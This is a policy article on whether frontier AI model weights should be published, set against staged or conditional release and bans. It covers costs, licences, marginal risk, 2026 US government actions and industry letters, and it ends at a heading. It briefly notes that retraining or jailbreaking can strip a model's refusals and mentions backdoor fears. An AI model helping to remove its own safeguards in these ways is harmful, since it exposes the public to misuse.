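# Publishing the weights of frontier AI models: staged and conditional release as alternatives to a ban

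## What it means to publish a model's weights

A large AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The developer starts with a design, called the architecture, and initial values for the weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, using a vast amount of text and other data, until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. The trained weights and a small amount of code are enough to run the model.

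Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most of the best-known American models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's own service or a licensed host. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Staged release and conditional release fall between a ban and unrestricted publication. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. In a conditional release, it publishes the weights only if the model passes tests or meets requirements set beforehand.

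### What a download allows

Most of the money spent on a leading AI model goes into training it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing such a model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer that publishes the weights gives away what that money produced, and everyone else pays only to run the model.

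Running a published model can still be expensive. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) priced the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model fills 405 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly $25,000 each, the chips cost about $200,000, excluding servers. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, it needs eleven chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights in a download of 1.56 terabytes, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). By the same arithmetic, just loading it takes twenty H100s, which cost about $500,000 at the same chip price. Hardly anyone will buy that much hardware for home use, but a company can, and others can rent it.

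Publishing the weights gives users several things that a paid service does not offer. One is privacy. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a hospital or bank can run the model on its own hardware without sending patient or client data to anyone. Researchers can also look inside the model and record its internal activity as it answers a question, which much research on AI safety and security requires.

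Above all, users can change the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. Some methods reduce the cost further by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. People fine-tune open-weight models to handle minority languages, draft legal documents or write up medical notes. They can then publish the modified copy, called a derivative, for others to use. But models are trained to refuse dangerous requests, and more training can undo this. Kapoor and colleagues noted that similar problems arise when closed developers sell fine-tuning as a service, as some do, although in that case the developer runs the job and sets its limits.

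Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, does not require the source model's weights, so it also works on closed models. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used it to make small versions of its R1 model, some of which run on a personal computer. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Keeping a model's weights private therefore does not keep all of its abilities private, though distilling a model takes a good deal more work than downloading it and produces only an imitation.

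### Open-weight is not open-source

News reports often call these models "open-source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. Version 1.0 requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, but they must describe it fully.

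Few prominent models qualify as open source. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licences and without their training code. Kimi K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That condition alone disqualifies K3. Willison credited Moonshot with consistently using the term "open weight" and not claiming that the model is "open source".

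An outsider who has only the weights can test what a model does but cannot check what data it learned from. Kapoor and colleagues noted that a researcher has to compare a model with its training data to find out whether it amplifies a bias in that data. A researcher also needs the data to check whether a suspiciously good test score only means that the questions were in the training set.

### Release goes one way

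A developer that starts with a hosted service can publish the weights later. Moonshot offered K3 only on its own platform from 16 July, then made it a public download on 27 July. Once published, weights cannot be fully withdrawn. A developer that regrets publishing can take down its own copy, and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people look for models, can remove theirs. Bengio and colleagues counted this as a real obstacle for casual misusers. It does little to stop a determined one, because copies remain on private disks and people can share them through file-sharing networks.

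A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses the ability to monitor much of the model's use. The operator of a hosted service handles every request, so it can look for signs of abuse and close an account. When people run a downloaded model on a private machine, the developer cannot see how they use it. Many people use open-weight models through commercial hosts, and Kapoor and colleagues suggested that developers could arrange some monitoring with those hosts, but a user who wants to avoid scrutiny will not choose a host that does this.

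Publishing the weights also makes flaws harder to fix reliably. If someone finds a way around a closed model's safeguards, the developer can fix it for every user at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it. The flawed version stays available indefinitely, and products that others have built on it keep the flaw. This is the main reason so much of the debate concerns what a developer should test before release.

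Some users want this permanence. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that used them. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) compared AI-simulated survey answers with those of real Koreans. It used one closed and one open-weight model, partly because researchers can rerun the same open weights indefinitely, whereas a hosted model may change over time. A firm that builds on downloaded weights also need not worry that its supplier will cut off access.

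A closed model stays closed only as long as its developer can protect the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

### The range of release options

Developers have several options between keeping a model inside the laboratory and letting anybody download it. Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, proposed treating these options as a range in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). She set out six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API (a programming interface that lets other software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. She treated gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosting, an API or a download. The table below adapts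 her levels. It leaves out staged release, which is a movement from one row to another over time, and adds hosted fine-tuning, which Bengio and colleagues list as a separate level.

| Option | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still see | What it can still limit or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use (Google's Flamingo) | Nothing directly | All use | Everything |
| Hosted service (Anthropic's Claude 4) | Send requests through an app or API | Requests and answers, by account | Can filter answers, cap use, block users, and change or retire the model |
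| Hosted fine-tuning (OpenAI's GPT-5) | Also train a variant on the developer's machines | The training job and later use of the variant | All of the above; can also refuse the job or delete the variant |
| Gated download (Meta's LLaMA 1) | Run and change a copy, if approved | Who applied, but not what they do | Can turn applicants away and stop new downloads; cannot retrieve copies |
| Public weights (Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1) | Run, change and pass on a copy | Nothing by default | Can set licence terms, which are hard to enforce, and take down its own copy |
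| Weights with data and code (BigScience's BLOOM) | Also study and repeat the training, given enough computing power | Nothing by default | As for public weights; cannot withdraw the recipe either |

The developer's control changes most between hosted fine-tuning and gated download. With hosted fine-tuning, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can enforce its rules by technical means. Once users can download the weights, the developer relies on promises and contracts. Solaiman called gating "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for downloads, since an approved user can send the files to a friend, though she still thought it a useful barrier. Meta's restrictions on who could have the LLaMA 1 weights, for example, proved hard to enforce in March 2023. Weights can also leak during a hosted first stage. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as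 a service, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

Contracts have some force against identifiable companies. Graham Webster and Kevin Xu, in *Kimi's Tightrope* (2026), expected nearly all cloud firms that resell AI models to need a deal with Moonshot, since almost all of them exceed its $20 million threshold. That gives Moonshot leverage over the businesses through which many people will use K3. It also gives the American government leverage, they argued, because officials can block a commercial agreement with a Chinese company more easily than they can stop Americans from downloading a file.

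Solaiman and her co-authors revised this account in 2025, arguing that a position on the gradient shows what a developer has made available but not who can use it. They proposed three further measures of access: resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (how much skill it takes), and utility (whether the model does what the user wants, for instance in a language the user speaks). By these measures, a closed model with an easy chat window may be more accessible to an unskilled criminal than a file that needs twenty expensive chips. The new measures are useful, but the older scale still matters because costs fall and other people supply what the developer left out. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Hardware was therefore no longer a barrier for ordinary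 users, and the release was still permanent.

### Marginal risk and the summer of 2026

Much of the argument about open weights depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models (including closed ones) and tools such as web search already make possible. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk if a hundred websites already explain it. Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of releases can each add an acceptably small amount of risk and still raise the total a great deal.

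It was easier to assume that the next open-weight model would add little when such models were well behind the frontier. Solaiman observed in 2023 that the language models at the open end of her gradient mostly had fewer than six billion weights, and that large companies usually kept their more powerful systems closed. Kimi K3 has more than 450 times as many weights. It also came close to the best closed models of its day. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of how investors responded to both Chinese models, reports that K3 ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on one test of professional work and second to Claude Fable 5 on another.

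Kimi K3's price was part of its appeal, though a smaller part than some headlines implied. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure text), against $10 for Fable and $5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot AI releases weights for Kimi K3* (2026). But that was about eleven times what DeepSeek had charged for its V3 model in early 2025, and most of the outside hosts on OpenRouter matched Moonshot's price. American companies were already turning to Chinese models because they were cheaper. Within days of K3's debut, Axios's *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models, and on 24 July a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter defending open weights. In October the three most heavily used models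 on OpenRouter were all Chinese. By mid-November officials had still imposed no restriction on Chinese AI companies, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

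## The case for restricting open release

In the dispute over open weights, people use the word "ban" for three different policies. One would forbid developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. Another would bar or discourage Americans from using foreign open-weight models, chiefly Chinese ones. A third would formally allow publication but impose requirements so demanding that no developer could comply and still publish. These policies have different backers, and a good argument for one may not support another.

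### Who has asked for what

Few prominent organisations have called outright for a ban on publishing weights. Gladstone AI, a consultancy hired by the State Department to assess the dangers of advanced AI, came closest in March 2024. It urged the American government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. The government did not take up the idea. After Nvidia, Microsoft and others published their letter in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that nobody had admitted to leading the opposing side. He reported that most AI safety organisations had stayed neutral, and that a few had proposed policies that would make open weights impossible but treated this as a side effect.

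According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), some senators have considered a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government a more general power to block unsafe models. Officials could block a hosted model at any time, but they would have to block an open-weight model before its weights were published.

Restrictions on foreign models have many more declared supporters. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Senator Tom Cotton later asked for a narrower ban, covering government agencies and their contractors, in a letter described in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. He feared backdoors (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) and warned that "auditing produces limited assurances".

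The charge that a rule is a ban in disguise usually comes from its opponents. A contributor to the law and policy journal Just Security, for example, argued that export controls on open models would require developers to check who their users are, which would destroy open access. A contributor to Tech Policy Press called banning open models "a terrible idea" but wanted their developers, like all others, to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Whether that requirement amounts to a ban depends on the model. If users can remove every safeguard, a developer can meet the standard only if the model is acceptably safe without them. The mandatory government reviews that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants for both open and closed models raise the same difficulty.

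### The argument from misuse

In September 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, published an early full statement of the case, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Elizabeth Seger, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues argued that developers would soon build some models for which the risks of publishing the weights could outweigh the benefits. They wrote that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". They accepted that openness brings outside scrutiny, faster progress and a wider spread of control, but suggested other ways to get some of these benefits, such as giving selected researchers deeper access. They also wanted governments to oversee open releases and enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

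Their argument rests on four premises, and events in 2026 have given its supporters new material for each.

The first premise is that nobody can take back published weights, whereas a developer can switch off a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop providing its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to foreigners without an export licence. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers because it could not verify every user's nationality in real time. Fable returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while only approved American institutions could use Mythos, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. No official could have Kimi K3 withdrawn in this way once its weights were public. The episode also gave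 foreign customers a reason to prefer open weights. President Macron of France warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, this would harm its own AI companies and the economies that build on them.

The second reason is that nobody can reliably monitor open models for misuse. Even legitimate use is hard to measure, because marketplaces such as OpenRouter do not record the use of models that companies run on their own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, pointed out that people can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

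Third, users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model. The two committees estimate that this would take a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM series. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy for advanced open-weight models, also lists jailbreaking, which means finding a prompt that gets a model to ignore its training to refuse. The cost and the result vary with the safeguard, so the experiments on removing safeguards need separate treatment.

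The fourth premise, about capability, has changed most since 2023. Seger and colleagues were writing about models they expected to see. In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding weaknesses in software, and it strictly limited who could use the model. Five months later, according to the House committees, an American developer reported that Zhipu's new model could build complete, working cyber exploits without human help, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far.

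If a capability is too dangerous to offer through a service that its developer can monitor and shut down, it is hard to see why it would be safe in a file that nobody can monitor or recall, unless something had changed in the meantime. For example, defenders might have repaired the weaknesses that the first model found.

The evidence for the fourth premise is weaker than the reasoning behind it. The committees' chairmen did not name the American developer in their foreword, and any such company competes with Zhipu. NIST's finding ranks the model only against other open-weight models. As recently as July, The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* noted that even K3 trailed the leading Western models by a wide margin on cybersecurity tests. The chairmen also cited a series of breaches at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September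 and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for probing networks, powered by a DeepSeek model. The breaches are a case of actual misuse, but they do not show that the attacker would have failed with other tools.

Some people accept most of this argument and still oppose acting on it now. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, agreed that anyone can retrain a published model to hack, and he doubted that open weights would last in the long term. But he expected the harm to grow in stages that the public would notice. He reasoned that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times more effective, and that an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one would be enough to make the government ban everything. He therefore thought safety advocates should save their political influence for the risk of AI taking control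 from humans, because a clever system would give no such warning. The best counterargument, which he raised himself, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the short period when AI helps only a little.

His plan has another weakness, which follows from the first premise. A ban passed after an attack would stop the next release, but the model the attacker used would stay in circulation, along with every other model published by then. Waiting therefore does little harm only if the last models published before the ban are not very dangerous.

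Alexander also counted on the best closed models staying about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, which would give society time to prepare. The House committees replied, in effect, that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. But their own example involves a gap of about five months, so the two sides roughly agree on the length of the lag and disagree about whether half a year is enough time to prepare.

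### Dean Ball's economic objection

Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist who had advised President Trump on AI, was one of the most quoted critics of open weights in 2026, and his argument was largely economic. He responded to K3 in a long post on X (News Anyway, *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3*, 2026). He mentioned danger, saying he was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed the release of models this good. But he also called open-weight models "decelerationist" because they "deter AI capex", the capital spending that pays for chips and data centres. The reasoning is that a company will not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model if a rival gives away one nearly as good. Ball thought a world dominated by open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state supplying AI as public infrastructure.

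Ball also described how the administration could drive American companies away from Chinese models without banning them. Agencies could issue soft guidance, such as a Federal Reserve bulletin about possible backdoors. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quoted him as saying this would create "enough regulatory risk that every regulated enterprise backs off". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called this use of regulatory uncertainty "completely unacceptable". Ball then said that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous. In an interview with Interconnects AI, a newsletter that covers open models, he had guessed that growing government control over AI would prove "profoundly good" for open weights in the long run.

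Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) answered that Ball misunderstood how markets create value. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* recalled that in 2000 Microsoft's chief executive had said much the same about Linux, the free operating system. Commercial software survived Linux, which supports Ball's critics, but the comparison is imperfect because no single company had to spend hundreds of millions of dollars before the first version of Linux could run. Ball may be right about investment, but that would mean open weights slow frontier AI development, which many people who fear misuse would consider a point in favour of open release.

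### From monitoring to pressure

The American government has so far been lenient toward open weights. Biden administration officials discussed export controls on AI models, and early signs pointed to a threshold based on computing power, according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. But in a July 2024 report on open-weight models, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting them for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect and regularly evaluate evidence, and build the capacity to act if the risks grew.

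California came closer to legislating in August 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The bill required developers to be able to shut down a model fully and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Supporters of open weights objected that developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, and legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies in the developer's control. Developers would still have had to take reasonable care over what modified versions might do. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings.

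In January 2025 the departing Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models and exempted any published weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, it favoured open models and credited them with "geostrategic value" because they might become global standards, as Rogin and Frankel noted in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*.

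The same administration was meanwhile seeking ways to keep out Chinese open models. In 2025 the Commerce Department drafted rules against them under its powers to protect supply chains, and it considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Other officials discussed security warnings to businesses and an executive order that would make American hosts of Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any compromise. Officials who worried about innovation blocked these plans. By July 2026 several of those officials had left and supporters of restrictions had a new argument in K3, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). One source told Axios that the strategy of using procurement rules, the threat of blacklisting and public warnings was "slower and more durable" than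 a ban.

For several weeks that summer, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries debated going further. The options included sanctions, the trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. OpenAI had also signed the industry letter against restricting open weights, and it told the paper that Chinese progress was a reason to create a national framework, not to oppose openness. After Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta protested, the administration backed down and focused on making American models more competitive.

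On 4 August, officials told AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the US government's new safety testing, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption made little practical difference because the programme was voluntary.

In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). An order made public in October barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies but left private companies free to use it, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that, as of mid-October, the government had still not blacklisted any Chinese developer over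 distillation.

The House investigation began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb had said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen model because it was "fast and cheap", and the House Select Committee on China quoted those words back to it. The committees later questioned the delivery company DoorDash. Their report, published on 20 November, made twelve recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, these included banning Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. The committees also called for a national programme to build American open-weight models, so they were not asking for a general ban on publication.

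*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) called the committees' report "a bit handwavy" about the specific dangers to companies that use Chinese models. The committees warned that ordinary security tests might miss problems, but Uren thought this was true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it already treated the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. Uren took the possibility of long-term dependence on China more seriously.

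That same week Reuters reported that the administration was considering a milder measure that would require companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI. Officials hoped to discourage its use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support. Airbnb said, in AsiaOne's copy of the report, that it used only a few Chinese models and ran them through approved American providers. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the China committee, welcomed the plan and said that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

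The November midterms made the next steps harder to predict. Democrats won both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so the Republican chairmen behind the House report will lose their posts in January. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the China committee, has said that America must lead on open models. Dille reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was lobbying Congress to keep open-weight models available (2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

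### What a national ban could achieve

The main objection to an American ban is that it would leave foreign weights available. A contributor to Just Security argued that ending American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Universities, start-ups and governments that cannot afford to train their own models would still need some to build on. Blacklisting also has limits, since Zhipu published the model that alarmed the House committees despite being on the Entity List.

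Supporters of restriction can reply that a partial ban can still be useful. An American ban on publishing weights would have little effect now, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest American models are closed. But it would prevent a future release by an American company at the frontier, and such a release could make dangerous capabilities public months before a Chinese developer did.

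Restrictions on foreign models could also reduce their use, which is now widespread. In August, 60 percent of American requests on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, according to Uren. Pressure alone seems to have some effect. Cursor told the House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". But the argument from misuse is not about companies that obey the law. If Airbnb gave up Qwen, it would be less exposed to backdoors and less dependent on China, but a criminal who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

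Rules for cloud companies might reach some of those criminals, because the largest models need more hardware than most people own. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints. Ball saw a risk that overly strict rules for these companies would drive customers to "sketchier providers".

The objection also depends on China continuing to publish model weights. The House committees noted reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. If it did, an American ban on publication would accomplish far more than it could today.

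## The coalition for open weights and what it asks for

The industry letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, gave opponents of restriction a shared statement. Microsoft "shepherded" it, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X. The letter appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, but its three pages never mention China, Moonshot or DeepSeek, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

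### The argument of the letter

The signatories argue from the history of open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and some of the American military's systems. They expect open weights to do for AI what shared code did for software. Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* objected that they were using the democratic reputation of open source to promote something less open. The objection is fair, because few open-weight models qualify as open source.

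In Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argue that open weights widen access to AI. A start-up, a university or a public agency can build on an advanced model without training one itself. It can run small specialised models for routine work and save the most expensive ones for problems that need them. This is a good argument for capable open-weight models, but it does not depend on publishing the newest ones. A company that wants to sort invoices cheaply can probably do it with last year's weights, so delaying each release by some months would do it little harm.

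The signatories also expect more competition among model developers, cloud providers, chip makers and application firms, because many companies can host and adapt the same model. They expect this to lower prices and spread the gains. The evidence from Kimi K3 is mixed, since several hosts offered it at once but most matched Moonshot's price.

A customer with its own copy of a model can keep its data private, adapt the model to its needs, and retain what it has built if a supplier raises prices or changes its plans. Willison thought the shutdown of Fable 5 in June gave the signatories good reason to worry about what the government might do to open models.

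On security, the signatories argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable capability to detect and respond to attacks. Unlike the argument from access, this one applies to frontier models, because older models may not be capable enough to counter current attacks. But it shows only that defenders need access, which a developer could also provide by approving them one at a time. Publication is better if there are too many defenders to approve, or if they need to change the model in ways that a hosted service would not permit.

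Finally, the signatories warn against depending on a few closed models. These models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and attackers can breach them. If much of the economy runs on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Published weights let many independent researchers look for flaws and develop safeguards, and the signatories note that transparency proved "more secure than obscurity" in open-source software. They say less about fixing flaws, which is harder once the weights are public.

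The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. GovAI's researchers used largely the same facts in 2023 to argue against publishing some models. The two sides disagree about what governments should do before a release.

### What the signatories want from government

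The letter contains a short list of requests. The signatories want policymakers to:

- expand access to computing power for start-ups and researchers;
- invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks;
- avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas";
- consider how strong applications built on top of models can give users more independence;
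- treat distillation as a legitimate technique, and deal with unlawful copying of closed models through targeted legal and commercial measures.

The letter's defence of distillation was the only part that surprised Willison. Two days earlier, the White House had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The signatories distinguish ordinary distillation from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but do not explain how to tell the two apart.

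They also leave "premature" undefined. The letter doesn't specify a test that a model must pass before release, the level of capability that would require one, or who would judge the result. It mentions rigorous evaluation and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, only as benefits that openness makes possible. A company could sign the letter whether it tests a model for six months before release or publishes it the day training ends.

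The signatories come closest to proposing a standard when they say they prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule would be sensible for most products, because a regulator can order a recall once harm appears, but nobody can recall published weights. The letter supports two readings of "demonstrated". If it means that a model has already hurt someone, a restriction would come too late for that model. If it includes harm demonstrated in a laboratory before release, the signatories have accepted the principle of conditional release and need only agree on the tests.

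### Who signed, and when

The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described the three as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) then reported on 27 July that OpenAI and Google had joined over the weekend. Willison counted 235 signatories on 2 August, including Amazon, and Microsoft listed more than 270 by 3 August, but Anthropic is not among them.

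Amazon's late signature shows why it is risky to guess a company's motives for not signing. On 26 July, the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) relayed an explanation from Forbes that Amazon had not signed because it was Anthropic's largest investor (*谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家*, 2026), but a week later Amazon had signed.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded on 27 July that his company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, he proposed tighter export controls on advanced chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether or not their developers publish the weights. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that in June, when Washington pulled Fable 5, Anthropic had argued much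 the same case as the signatories.

Signing the letter committed a company to very little. It never mentions China, so OpenAI could sign it despite reportedly pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published another letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which OpenAI's chief scientist signed. It asked the American government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI development.

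Huang was an awkward spokesman for a letter about American leadership. He had called Chinese open models "excellent", and Fortune (2026) noted that President Xi was using much the same language about openness that July. In November Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and director, effective immediately.

### The start-ups' letter

Two days before the industry letter, the Little Tech Association, a new group for small American technology companies, wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups. Its letter addressed whether Americans should be free to use Chinese open-weight models, a question the larger companies avoided. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* quoted one member, Suhail Doshi, who predicted that a ban would cause "hundreds of companies to shut down immediately" and said this "would be great for Anthropic".

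The association supported its case with a survey of founders connected to Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. Nearly half of the companies that responded ran most of their live products on open-weight models, usually through American providers or on their own hardware. Exame's *'Imposto sobre IA'* (2026) cautioned that the figure comes from the association and that nobody has independently verified it. Founders who feared a ban may also have been more likely to respond.

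The start-ups' letter is more useful than the industry one for making policy because it contains a rule for when the government may step in. According to Exame, the first of its five principles is that American developers should remain free to publish weights unless the government shows that publication itself creates a material risk and that narrower safeguards would not be enough. To show this in time to stop a release, officials would have to test the model beforehand or rely on someone who had. The principle therefore seems to require some testing before publication, even though the association wrote it to protect the freedom to publish.

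The association also accepted that federal agencies could set stricter requirements for models controlled by foreign adversaries and used in government systems or critical infrastructure, but argued that hosting or fine-tuning public weights inside the United States should not by itself trigger them. Because anyone can copy published weights across borders at almost no cost, the association wanted the government to focus on rules it can monitor and enforce.

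### The Open Secure AI Alliance

On 27 July Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops open tools for defending software and AI agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks on their own). Its members include Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Mistral, and Amazon and Visa joined in early August. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* does not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as partners, so the Alliance overlaps with the letter's signatories but is a separate group.

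Nvidia largely directed the Alliance at first. In *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) saw this as a drawback in an industry consortium. On 2 September the Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The organisations described the foundation as a neutral home, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026).

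The Alliance's founders argue that governments should treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Their main example is the July attack on Hugging Face. Closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation, and the company used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, to analyse more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. A later Zhipu model alarmed the House committees.

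#### The members' tools

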